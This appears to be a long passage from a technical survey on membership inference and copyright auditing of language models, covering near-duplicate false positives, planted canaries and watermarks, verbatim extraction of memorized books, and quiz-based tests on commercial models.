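Even someone with the complete training data has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as copies. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) uses a common rule, under which a text is a member if it shares at least one run of $n$ tokens with a training document. To check for leaked test questions, GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters, while Llama 3's looked for shared runs of eight tokens.

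Liu and colleagues tested whether this rule matches what a model can reproduce. They trained GPT-2-style models and collected 50-token sequences that a model completed exactly when given the first 25 tokens. Then they deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. When they used a stricter filter that also deleted partial matches, the model trained on the remaining data completed about 1%. Some of the sequences it completed had near-duplicates or shorter fragments in the data, and others were predictable patterns such as counting. The 40% figure covers only sequences that the first model had memorized, so it is weak evidence about typical text, but it shows that a model may still learn a text after its exact copies are deleted.

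Near-copies also strengthen a model's memory of the original. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted invented 100-token passages in 100 public-domain books and fine-tuned a small model on them. A membership test had an AUC of 0.59 for passages that appeared once and 0.90 for passages that appeared ten times. When nine of the ten copies each differed from the original in four tokens, the AUC was still 0.87. The original was always in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show what near-copies do on their own. Near-copies are common. Almost 30% of the repeated sequences that Shilov and colleagues collected from the Pile had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed.

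### How an accused developer could answer

Rezaei and Liu (2022) gave an early warning about near-copies in their work on image classifiers, *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They imagine a trial in which an auditor gives the judge a list of images that a company allegedly trained on, with proof that the test has a low false positive rate (FPR). The company responds with similar images that everyone agrees it did not use. If the test wrongly flags these far more often than the auditor claimed, the judge dismisses the case.

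The experiment used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and took the lookalikes from another public collection. For one classifier, the false-positive rate (FPR) of the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) rose from 0.034% on ordinary images to about 1.1% on lookalikes. Another test's FPR rose about 1,800-fold, from 0.003% to roughly 5%. These ratios are large partly because the starting rates were tiny, and both tests still classified most lookalikes correctly. But at such strict settings a test also identifies very few members, so a few extra false positives can outnumber the members it correctly identifies.

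Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests detect "memorized subpopulations", groups of similar items of which the model saw at least one. They compare this with forensic science, where an expert who reports a DNA match has to calculate how common the profile is in the relevant population, because gene variants differ in frequency between ethnic groups. In studies of firearm matching, examiners made false matches 0.02% of the time when the right gun was always among the choices, and 1.5% of the time in a similar study where it could be absent. Rezaei and Liu would therefore use membership inference to guide an investigation, or where other evidence rules out similar items, but would not let a prosecution rest on it alone.

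The classifier in these examples was badly overfitted, labelling 97% of its training images correctly but only 58% of new ones. In the imagined trial, the accused also chooses the lookalikes, and a company that can search for a test's failures will probably find some. The reply is convincing only if the lookalikes are realistic alternatives that the developer could easily have used in place of the disputed item. Such alternatives plainly exist for a syndicated news article.

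### Four possible training sets

*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* measured the problem on text by separately varying whether the training data includes the exact text and whether it includes near-copies. This gives four possible training sets. The usual test considers only two, comparing a model trained on the text with a model trained on neither the text nor anything like it, so its false positive rate doesn't include cases where a developer used only near-copies.

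Write $P_{00}$ for the chance of flagging an unused text with no near-copies in the training data, and $P_{01}$ for the same chance when near-copies are present. If a share $\pi$ of the unused texts have near-copies in the training data, the actual rate is

$$\text{FPR}=(1-\pi)P_{00}+\pi P_{01}$$

The main experiment used CC-News, a collection of news articles from the web. The researchers found 200 passages with natural near-copies, mostly from syndication, and 100 without any. They removed identical copies and fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters 128 times, with the near-copies present in half of the runs. With a LiRA threshold meant to allow 1% false positives, the test flagged 99.7% of the unused passages whose near-copies were in the training data. If one in ten unused passages had near-copies in the training data, the overall false positive rate would be about 10.9%.

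A positive verdict multiplied the odds that the developer used the exact passage by about 62 when there were no near-copies. When there were near-copies, it multiplied the odds by 1.0, so it provided no evidence that the developer used that passage. In a similar experiment on Wikipedia text, the false positive rate rose from 1.4% to 81%.

Developers often remove near-duplicates before training, but this did not prevent the false positives. The researchers deleted near-copies above a common similarity limit and retrained the model. Passages with near-copies below that limit were still wrongly flagged as training data 92% to 99% of the time, at a threshold meant to keep such errors to 5%.

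The four training sets make it possible to ask three separate questions about CC-News:

| Question | Training sets compared | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use this exact passage, if it used no near-copies? | Passage only / neither | 0.87 |
| Did the developer use near-copies, if it did not use the passage? | Near-copies only / neither | 0.98 |
| Did the developer use the passage as well as its near-copies? | Both / near-copies only | 0.75 |

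The exact passage leaves a trace of its own, as the last row shows. A tester who includes all the near-copies in her reference models can detect it, identifying 64% of members with a false positive rate of about 2%. But she has to know what the near-copies are. In a test with eight near-copies per passage and a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, the actual rate was 70% when the reference models included one of the eight, 19% with two and 6% with four. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because one strict enough to hold the rate at 5% when near-copies exist identified none of the members without near-copies and 17% of those with them.

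These figures come from fine-tuning on a few thousand passages, where each near-copy has a large effect, so the 99.7% rate should not carry over to pre-training. In the OLMo 2 twin experiment, even documents used once were hard to detect, so a single near-copy could hardly cause false positives at a similar rate. But if a near-copy changes the score about as much as the original does, a positive result still can't show which of them the developer used. Dataset inference would presumably add up the effects of near-copies over many articles, just as it does for the articles themselves.

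### Edited members that the tests missed

The paper that introduced the MIMIR benchmark reports the opposite error. Its test texts were arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles from a Pythia model's training data, with one, 10 or 25 tokens in each replaced by random ones. Two tests were run on them, with thresholds that flagged 1%, 5% or 10% of ordinary non-members. The plain loss flagged none of the edited texts at any threshold. Even at the 10% threshold, the reference score flagged less than 1% of the texts with a single changed token. Both tests were therefore less likely to flag an edited member than a text the model had never seen.

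The tests classified the edited texts as non-members, which is correct under the strict definition because those exact texts were not in the training data. It is an error only if the question is whether the model learned the content. The tests also missed most unedited members.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments altered different texts. In the MIMIR experiment, the model had trained on the original, and the tester scored the altered version. Any model gives a very low probability to a random token in the middle of a sentence. If one such token has a negative log-probability of 14 instead of 2 in a 200-token text, the loss rises by 12/200, or 0.06. That is nearly three times the 0.022 by which a single exposure lowered a document's loss in the OLMo 2 experiment, so one such token can hide the whole effect of training.

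In the CC-News experiment, the model had trained on the altered versions, and the tester scored the original, an ordinary article with no odd words. Most of its phrases had appeared in the altered versions, so the model's loss on it fell. Unlike the plain loss, LiRA also allows for how hard each article is to predict.

The kind of alteration also matters:

| Text in the training data | Text that the tester scored | Share flagged | Rate the threshold was meant to allow |
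|---|---|---|---|
| Natural near-copies | Original news passage | 88% (loss), 99.7% (LiRA) | 5% |
| Paraphrases with almost no phrases in common | Original news passage | 10% (loss) | 5% |
| Original | Copy with 5% of tokens replaced by similar words | 2% to 3% (loss), 4% to 8% (reference) | 10% |
| Original | Copy with one random token | 0% (loss), under 1% (reference) | 10% |

### Scores that follow wording

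In both experiments on CC-News, the near-copies and the paraphrases reported the same facts as the original, but false positives were frequent only when the training data repeated the original's words. Heavier training weakens this pattern. After several passes of fine-tuning on another set of news texts, the presence of paraphrases alone was detectable with an AUC of 0.89.

*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* bases a legal argument on this dependence on wording. It describes a case in which a prosecutor shows a judge a text and a membership score as evidence that the accused developer trained on the text. The developer may have reworded its training data, either for ordinary reasons or to hide its sources. The judge cannot inspect the data and has to decide by comparing the score with a fixed threshold.

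The paper argues that evidence is reliable in this setting only if rewording does not change the verdict. If $A(x;M)$ is the score of text $x$ under model $M$, and $T(x)$ is any version of $x$ with the same meaning, the requirement is that

$$|A(x;M)-A(T(x);M)|<\varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. Unless the original score is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold, the two versions then get the same verdict.

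To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on either original or reworded texts and scored the originals. With a light form of fine-tuning, the average AUC of eight tests fell from about 0.68 to about 0.58. The models trained on reworded text did at least as well as those trained on the originals on questions meant to measure what they had learned, which suggests they had kept the content. But the fine-tuned models scored only a few points above the model without fine-tuning, so those questions were not a sensitive measure. After full fine-tuning on reworded text, the AUC remained between 0.7 and 0.8. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that a threshold is still unreliable if rewording can shift the scores so much.

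The experiment doesn't test the formal requirement directly, because the formula compares two versions of a text under one model, whereas the researchers changed the training text and scored the same original under different models. The MIMIR edits are closer to what the formula describes. Rewording also mainly causes tests to miss members, so a developer could not cite it to dispute a positive result, though it is a good reason to distrust a negative one.

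This requirement also conflicts with the one in the near-duplicate study. A test that gives the same result for every rewording cannot tell an exact text from a paraphrase, so no score can meet both requirements. The accuser therefore has to state first whether she claims that the developer used one particular record or any version of it.

Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, set out a looser definition that allows for the second claim. A text $x$ counts as a member of the dataset $D$ if $D$ contains some text $x'$ within a distance $r$ of it:

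$$\text{there is an }x'\in D\text{ such that }d(x,x')\le r$$

A radius of zero gives the strict definition. With a larger radius, a positive score means only that the developer used at least one text in the neighbourhood. The distance $d$ could measure shared phrases, edits or similarity of meaning, and the verdict may depend on which one the parties choose. Mangaokar and colleagues also show that, even under this looser definition, someone who tampers with the training data can mislead the tests in either direction.

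### When the exact source matters

A developer who copied a pirated repost of a novel copied the novelist's work, so she may not care which file it came from. A positive result that only indicates "this text or a close copy" still supports her claim, provided that the other objections to the test have been met. She would do best to test passages that have rarely been quoted, because lawful quotations could also have raised the scores of famous ones.

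Showing that a developer used one particular source takes more than a positive result. Suppose a news agency licenses a story to a developer, and a newspaper that ran the same story accuses the developer of taking it from the newspaper's website without permission. If the two versions are identical, no membership score can distinguish them. If they differ by a few words, the newspaper would need a test that accounts for every other version in circulation. The publisher of a new edition of *Pride and Prejudice* has a similar problem, since the novel itself is freely available. Only the edition's new material, such as its introduction and notes, could be evidence that the developer used that edition.

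*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* recommends that an auditor who cannot rule out near-copies give no verdict on the exact record and report only whether the model saw some version of the text. To establish the source, the parties would need the training data itself, a signed list of its contents, or logs of what the developer's crawler downloaded.

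## Marks planted in advance and text extracted from the model

Membership scores and dataset inference both depend on comparison texts that an author can rarely supply. Without them, she can plant a random mark in her text before publishing it, and later test whether a model gives that mark a higher probability than other marks she might have drawn. This lets her calculate an upper limit on the false positive rate (FPR). Alternatively, she can get the model to write out a passage of her text so long that it is very unlikely to have produced it by chance. She can't calculate a limit on the FPR for this method, but the rate is probably tiny if she chooses the passage well.

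### A random number in each article

In the earlier example, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. The site can hide the number in the page's code, where a web crawler will collect it but no reader will see it. Years later, the site computes a model's loss on all billion possible numbers and finds the real one among the 1% with the lowest loss. If the site makes an accusation only when the real number falls in that 1%, the FPR is at most 1%, by the lemma of Zhang, Das and colleagues.

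The argument fails if the developer can dispute how the number was chosen. The site should therefore choose the number by a documented random process, record the number before publishing the page, and decide in advance what result would justify an accusation. Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, suggests keeping the marks in sealed escrow. If another website republishes the page with the hidden number, a positive result shows only that the developer used some copy of the page.

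A number that appears once in the training data rarely stands out, but the site can draw a new number for every article and combine the results. If the developer used none of the articles, each planted number is equally likely to take any rank, independently of the others. With 100 articles, about one number should rank in the best 1% by chance, and the probability that five or more do is about 0.3%.

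Averaging the ranks makes better use of weak signals. Express each rank as a percentile, with 0 for the lowest loss and 100 for the highest. For an innocent developer, the average over $n$ articles, $\bar{r}$, should be close to 50, with a standard deviation of $28.9/\sqrt{n}$. The z-score is therefore

$$z=\frac{50-\bar{r}}{28.9/\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 articles and an average percentile of 40, z is about 3.5 and the p-value about 0.0003. An average of 40 corresponds to an AUC of only 0.60 for a single canary. If the AUC were 0.55, the site would need 400 articles to get the same p-value.

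Dataset inference uses similar arithmetic, but its scores are not independent because passages by one author are alike. Canaries avoid this problem because each is drawn separately at random, so the draws are independent even when the articles are alike. The site has to report every canary it planted, because reporting only the most incriminating ones would make the p-value meaningless.

Alternatively, the site could put the same number in every article. The model would be more likely to memorize it, but the site would have only one random number to test. One can be enough, because a number that ranks first among a million random alternatives is very strong evidence. Most experiments have repeated a mark this way.

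### Traps in 7,500 books

Mapmakers used to add a fictitious street to a map so they could recognise copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same idea on CroissantLLM, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They inserted a different invented passage into each of 7,500 public-domain books, and the model's developers included the books in its 3 trillion tokens of training text. These traps were 25, 50 or 100 tokens long and appeared between one and 1,000 times in a book. The model trained on each book twice, so it processed the most frequent traps about 2,000 times.

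Without traps, the books were almost undetectable. Two existing tests for whole books had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524. For the traps, the best score was usually the model's loss divided by that of a reference model, Llama 2. It gave these AUCs:

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
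| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, so most of the values below 0.55 are hard to distinguish from guessing. Detection also depended on how predictable the wording was. For the longest and most frequent traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for predictable text to about 0.8 for text to which Llama 2 assigned a very low probability.

Even an AUC of 0.748 is too low to support an accusation over one book. Across ten books, each with its own trap, the traps' average percentile would be about 25. If the developer were innocent, the average would be that low or lower only about 0.3% of the time. Meeus and colleagues did not calculate such a p-value, but an author could calculate one by generating more traps in the same way and ranking the real one among them.

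A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add up to 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment, which is too much to print in a novel. A web publisher could hide the traps instead, and the researchers confirmed that a common web crawler collected one from an invisible part of a page.

### Random characters and hashes

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added one random string of characters to many documents in a collection. Their test compares the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings, so it has a known error rate. In a model with 70 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, the evidence grew stronger as they marked more documents, but improved little beyond 200. Longer strings worked better because loss averaged over more characters varies less between random strings.

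They also tested larger scales, using an 80-character string placed in 256 documents. When they added training data, the string became harder to detect in a 70-million-parameter model, but the loss on it barely changed in a 410-million-parameter model. Such marks may therefore remain detectable if developers enlarge their models along with their datasets.

A second kind of mark replaces ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which readers don't notice. It was about as detectable in the trained model as a random string of 20 characters. Unlike random strings, these marks became harder to detect when several rights holders used them, because the model had then trained on most of the possible misspellings of common words.

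Wei and colleagues also studied a much larger model, the open 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, using hashes that already appeared in its training data. They estimated that a hash had to occur at least 90 times for reliable detection, which they defined as a loss two standard deviations below the average for random hashes. The loss on some 128-character hashes was more than ten standard deviations below that average after as few as 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100. Two long hashes that occurred many times gave weak results because most of their occurrences were in a single document.

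The figure of 90 is a rough guide rather than a measured threshold. The researchers did not control where the hashes appeared, and two standard deviations is weak evidence for an accusation. The test also requires the model's token probabilities.

### One version published and the rest kept private

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, avoid repetition by pooling evidence from many documents. The author has a language model rephrase each document several times. Each version carries a watermark, a slight preference for certain words that depends on a secret key. She publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private. For document $i$ with $m$ private versions, the test computes

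$$d_i=\text{PPL}(\text{public}_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{PPL}(\text{private}_{i,j})$$

where PPL is the disputed model's perplexity. If the average of $d_i$ is clearly below zero, the model predicts the published versions better than the private ones, which suggests that the developer trained on them. Subtracting versions of the same document removes most of the variation in how predictable the documents are.

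The researchers continued training a Pythia model with one billion parameters on 6.7 billion tokens. These included four sets of test questions, each of which appeared only once and made up less than 0.001% of the total. The method detected all four, with p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007. Dataset inference, using the private versions as its held-out set, detected none. Rephrasing without watermarks also worked, but with higher p-values, between 0.001 and 0.02.

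On a model that had not trained on the marked texts, p-values ranged from 0.21 to 0.55. Rastogi and colleagues also tested the trained model on texts it had not trained on, taken from the same collections and marked with the same keys, and got values from 0.07 to 0.73. These twelve checks are too few to establish a low error rate, so the main reason to trust the method is that the version is chosen at random. The author should make that choice separately for each document, because if one key were used throughout, a model that happened to favour the words that key promotes could produce the same bias in every document.

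Other watermark tests need far more marked text. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite one that works when 5% of the training text carries the watermark, a share that no single author could reach in pre-training. The rephrasing method, however, requires the author to publish a machine's version of her work, which may be acceptable for test questions but hardly for a novel.

### Synonyms, invented facts and a simulation

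In *LexiMark*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) mark a text while keeping most of the author's wording. They replace the least predictable words in each sentence with even less predictable synonyms, such as "sluggish" for "lazy". They tested this on seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning the larger ones and continuing the pre-training of the smaller ones. The marks raised the AUC of membership tests by 2.5% to 25.7% over earlier methods. In tests for a whole collection, six records were enough for a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 40 without marks.

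These marks make training easier to detect, but they don't limit false positives the way a random string does. Because the method picks synonyms for their unpredictability rather than at random, the lemma does not apply and the tester still needs comparable non-members. The results also don't show that six records would be enough after ordinary pre-training, which leaves a much fainter trace than fine-tuning.

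For a model that provides only written answers, *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes planting facts about invented things in a text and later asking the model about them. The paper reports that such facts survive data filtering better than random strings do. But people can repeat an invented fact, and the developer might then collect it from someone else's page.

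Weinberg reports an AUC of 0.892 for five kinds of mark in 36,000 simulated trials, and 0.864 after complete paraphrasing. He used a program to draw the scores for trained and untrained models from two bell curves, rather than training any language models, and set the distance between the curves with a formula based on earlier studies. The results therefore follow from his assumptions and are not evidence that the marks work. He names testing on real models as the next step.

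### Whether deduplication removes the marks

Developers usually remove duplicates by comparing whole documents, which does not remove a string repeated across different articles. A stricter filter that deletes repeated passages could remove both the traps and the repeated random strings. Such a filter takes a great deal of computing power on terabytes of text, and Meeus and colleagues argue that it can also harm the model. Neither kind of filter should remove marks that appear only once.

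| Mark | Copies or documents needed in the experiments | Effect of removing repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| Trap of 100 tokens | 1,000 copies in a book for an AUC of 0.748 | Removes most copies |
| Random string | Little gain beyond 200 documents in a small model; about 90 occurrences in BLOOM | Can remove most copies |
| Watermarked rephrasings | One copy of each text, pooled over a collection | Should have little effect |
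| Synonyms | Six records, after fine-tuning or further training | Should have little effect |

In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, Shilov and colleagues suggest changing a few words in each copy of a trap so that the copies no longer match exactly but still reinforce one another. They accept that a developer who knew about the traps could probably remove them.

None of these marks can help with text that a developer has already collected. An author can add a canary to a new edition, but it can't show whether a model was trained on the old one. Unless the old text happened to contain a random string, such as a hash, she has to rely on its ordinary wording as evidence.

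### Why a long extracted passage is strong evidence

If a model writes out 50 consecutive tokens of an unusual text, coincidence is a poor explanation. Zhang, Das and colleagues express this as another ranking test. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of prompts the tester tries and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of plausible continuations. If all the continuations were about equally likely beforehand, then

$$\text{FPR}\lesssim\frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

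Suppose the writer had just two plausible choices at each of 50 tokens. That makes $2^{50}$ possible passages, or about $10^{15}$. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts has an FPR of about one in a trillion.

This argument supports a tiny error rate but doesn't prove one, because nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real prompt, and they are never equally likely. Passages with few plausible continuations make poor evidence. Almost any model will continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8". If a prompt asks the model to repeat a string, the repetition doesn't show that the model was trained on it. The opening of a news report about a secret intelligence finding could continue in countless ways, so reproducing the actual text is better evidence.

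### How to calculate an extraction probability

A model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it may reproduce a passage on one attempt and not on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate how often it would succeed. They take 100 tokens of a book, use the first 50 as the prompt, and multiply the probabilities of the next 50:

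$$p_z=\prod_{t=51}^{100}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The calculation assumes a common setting in which the model chooses only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If the book's next token is not among those 40 at any step, the probability of generating the whole passage is zero. The calculation takes a single pass through the text and needs the model's token probabilities, which anyone can obtain when the developer has released the weights.

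In this test, a passage counts as extracted if $p_z$ is at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. For 50 tokens, that requires an average probability of about 87% per token. At an ordinary loss of 2.5 per token, the probability of generating all 50 would be around $10^{-54}$.

### Two hundred books in fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues applied this to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. They started a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

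Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole text.

This result also answers most of the objection about fame that Zhang, Das and colleagues raised with the same book. A model could learn the hero's name and the plot from reviews and encyclopedia articles, and some famous lines from quotations, but it could not learn the whole novel word for word from these sources. The developer must have trained on most of the text in some form, although the output does not show whether that was one complete copy or many long excerpts.

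### Allowing for small changes

Requiring an exact match would miss a paragraph that a model reproduces except for a comma, perhaps because the model trained on several editions. A follow-up by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also counts continuations that differ from the original by up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens.

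There are too many such variants to check one by one, since replacing just two of 50 tokens allows more than a trillion. The method therefore builds the continuation one token at a time, keeping only the 20 most probable versions at each step. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the versions that are close enough to the original. The search can miss some variants, so the sum is a lower limit on the true probability. The method takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, whereas an accurate estimate from random samples could take 100,000.

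The number of passages from *The Great Gatsby* that could be extracted from Llama 2 was 240 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 535 for the one with 13 billion and 4,324 for the one with 70 billion. Of the 4,324 passages, 1,606 had failed the test for exact matches, including one that differed from the book only by a space after a dash.

Accepting variants also makes it easier for a model to match a text it was never trained on, so the researchers ran a negative control. They tested OLMo 2 on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from pages written after its training data ended. The 32-billion-parameter version reproduced 2.57% of the training passages, or 1.42% counting only exact matches. The rates for the later passages stayed close to zero.

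The control uses later text, which may be harder to predict than older text that the developer left out, so it may understate the rate of false matches. It is also small for such a rare event. Even with no matches in 5,000 passages, the true rate could be as high as 0.06%, or about 16 false matches among the 27,000 passages of *The Great Gatsby*. A few isolated matches are therefore weak evidence, though thousands throughout a book are very strong evidence.

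### Text that models complete without a copy

Liu and colleagues object that a model may still complete a text after every exact copy has been deleted from its training data, as happened with about 40% of the memorized sequences in the experiment described earlier. The few sequences that a model still completed after a stricter filter include a list of consecutive dates, the letters of the alphabet, a repeated heading, and the American presidents with their terms of office. These have few plausible continuations, so the argument from coincidence does not apply to them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used the same design with a small OLMo 2 model and found that software licences and other standard wording were especially common among the memorized sequences. An accuser should exclude such passages before testing a model.

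The 40% figure is harder to dismiss because it includes sequences whose near-copies or fragments remained in the training data. Extraction can therefore show that the developer trained on these words in some form, but not that it used a particular file. If the extracted passages are long and come from many parts of a book, the model is unlikely to have learned them from quotations.

### When extraction fails

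A failed extraction is not evidence that the developer left the text out of the training data. The largest OLMo 2 model reproduced fewer than 3% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, even when small changes were allowed. The usual method, which takes the most probable token at every step and accepts only an exact match, recovered 0.61%.

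## Tests on commercial models with undisclosed training data

When a model doesn't reproduce a text, someone who can see only its written replies can still test whether it was trained on the text by asking it questions about the text or having it continue short passages. Researchers have tried both methods on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Nobody outside these companies can check the results, so their reliability depends on the quality of the comparison texts and how well the test has performed on open models.

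### Picking the real passage

Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, turned books into multiple-choice quizzes. They assume that a model can pick out an author's exact words more easily if its developer trained it on them. The test has four steps:

1. Take about 30 passages from the suspect book, each around 128 tokens long, and have another language model write three paraphrases of each. They used Claude 2.
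2. Show the disputed model the real passage and its paraphrases, labelled A to D, and ask which is real. Repeat the question for all 24 possible orders, because models tend to favour certain letters.
3. Calculate the share of correct answers for the whole book. Thirty passages give 720 answers, of which guessing would get about 180 right.
4. Do the same with books published after the model's training data ended. If the model does clearly better on the suspect book, conclude that the developer probably trained on it.

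The fourth step is essential because a model may recognise machine-written paraphrases by their style, whether or not it was trained on the book. The newer books are meant to show how well the model can do using style alone.

Duarte and colleagues used 165 books. The suspect books, many of them bestsellers, came out in 2021 or earlier, and the comparison books in 2023 or later. ChatGPT picked the real passage from suspect books 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. The 72% is the share of quiz questions answered correctly, although the paper's abstract presents it as accuracy in "detecting suspect books" and compares it with about 4% for earlier methods. The two percentages are not comparable, because the earlier methods required the model to complete a passage, which it would almost never do by guessing.

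On five models that gave token probabilities, DE-COP distinguished books suspected of being in the training data from newer books with an average AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.840 for Min-K% Prob. A simpler score, which compares a text's perplexity before and after lowercasing, reached 0.900.

### Old bestsellers against new books

Ninety of the 165 titles came from BookMIA, the benchmark on which a word classifier had reached an AUC of 0.914 without using a language model. Duarte and colleagues did not run such a blind baseline, but their results suggest that the two groups of books are easy to tell apart. Plain perplexity had an AUC of 0.892 on Llama 2 70B, although it barely beats guessing when members and non-members come from the same source. Strong memorization of famous books could explain part of this high AUC, and differences between old and new books could explain the rest.

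As a check, ten people took the quiz on passages from both groups. They got 34% right overall and did slightly better on the newer books, which suggests the older paraphrases were not easier for people to spot. But a language model may notice differences that people miss, and some of the ten were not native speakers and may have struggled with older English.

Duarte and colleagues also tried to validate the test on 50 arXiv papers, half from before 2022 and half from 2023. The AUC was 0.908 for Claude 2.1 and 0.726 for Llama 2 70B. The two groups again differ in date, and nobody had confirmed that the developers trained on the older papers. The reported p-values are also far too small. The one for Llama 2 70B is about $10^{-12}$, but an AUC of 0.726 with 25 papers in each group corresponds to roughly 0.003. The researchers resampled the same papers ten times and ran their t-test on the accuracies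 from all ten rounds, which apparently counted each paper about ten times.

A year later, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues ran DE-COP on models with public training data in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). Its AUC was 0.50 on all four Pythia models and 0.49 to 0.50 on four versions of OLMo, no better than guessing. They suspect that weaker models cannot handle the quiz format. If so, DE-COP may still work on stronger models, but it has not yet succeeded on a model whose training data is known.

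Duarte and colleagues also acknowledge that online quotations from bestsellers may have raised the suspect books' scores. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that DE-COP is slow and that its dataset contains errors.

### Paywalled books from O'Reilly Media

The quotation problem should affect paywalled text less. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) applied DE-COP to 13,962 paragraphs from 34 legally obtained books from the technology publisher O'Reilly Media. They tested publicly accessible passages separately from paywalled ones.

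GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82 on paywalled passages. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored relatively higher on public passages, and the test found no evidence that the smaller GPT-4o mini was trained on either kind. Rosenblat and colleagues take the result as evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on books it had no permission to use.

Only five of the 34 books came out after the training cutoff, so the result depends heavily on those five. The AUC of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.09. Chance alone would produce an AUC that high only about 1% of the time, so the older and newer books probably do differ. The evidence for any single book is far weaker. By the ranking method used earlier for an author's chapter, even a book that scored above all five newer books would have a p-value of 1/6.

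Parts of two of the five comparison books had also been online earlier. If OpenAI had trained on those parts, the books would look more familiar than they should, and the test would understate the difference.

Rosenblat and colleagues checked for other explanations by repeating the analysis with a false cutoff date, which can reveal whether the test reacts to a book's age, and by running a permutation test to see whether the result could be due to chance. They did not train a classifier on the text alone or try their procedure on a model with known training data. Technology books change quickly as new programming tools and versions replace old ones, so a shift in vocabulary between the older and newer books is a serious possibility.

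GPT-4o mini might seem to rule this out. Its training data also ends in late 2023, so a difference in date should have affected it too. But a smaller model may be worse at noticing such differences, or at the quiz itself. When Hallinan and colleagues ran DE-COP on GPT-4o mini with old and new Wikipedia articles, the AUC was 0.44, while another test on the same model and benchmark reached 0.73. GPT-4o itself scored only 0.50 on DE-COP there, although OpenAI very probably trained it on Wikipedia. (They used GPT-4o instead of Claude to write the paraphrases, which may have made the quiz harder or easier.)

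The researchers accept that the text could have reached OpenAI through quotations on other sites or through LibGen, a library of pirated books. Training on a LibGen copy would still be training on O'Reilly's books, but it would not show that OpenAI got past the publisher's paywall.

Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, founded the company whose books they tested, and the paper discloses the conflict of interest. In a post for O'Reilly Media, he wrote that reports of Meta training on LibGen had made him wonder whether OpenAI had done the same. The Social Science Research Council (2025), which hosted the project behind the study, announced it under a headline that presented training on non-public copyrighted content as an established fact. An AUC based on five comparison books does not justify that certainty.

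### Continuing a text from its first half

Hallinan and colleagues replaced the quiz with a continuation task. They give the model the first half of a document, ask it to reproduce the rest, and collect 50 or 100 different continuations. For each one they compute n-gram coverage, the share of the real second half made up of word sequences that also appear in the continuation. Sequences below a minimum length don't count. If the real second half has 100 words and a continuation contains one matching run of 12 words and another of 8, the coverage is 20%. The document's membership score is the highest coverage among its continuations.

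This test is a looser version of verbatim extraction, because a few matching phrases can raise the score even if the model never reproduces a whole passage. It is also faster than DE-COP, which took 2.6 times as long in one comparison.

On BookMIA, the coverage score had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91 for three versions of GPT-3.5. On WikiMIA-24, an update of WikiMIA, its AUC was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Both benchmarks separate members from non-members by date, which Hallinan and colleagues warn in footnotes may distort the results. They explain that few other benchmarks exist for models with undisclosed training data.

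They therefore built a harder set from two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and one edited in 2024 or later. Both versions cover the same subject, and their lengths differ by no more than 20%. On this set, the AUC fell to 0.57 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-4o.

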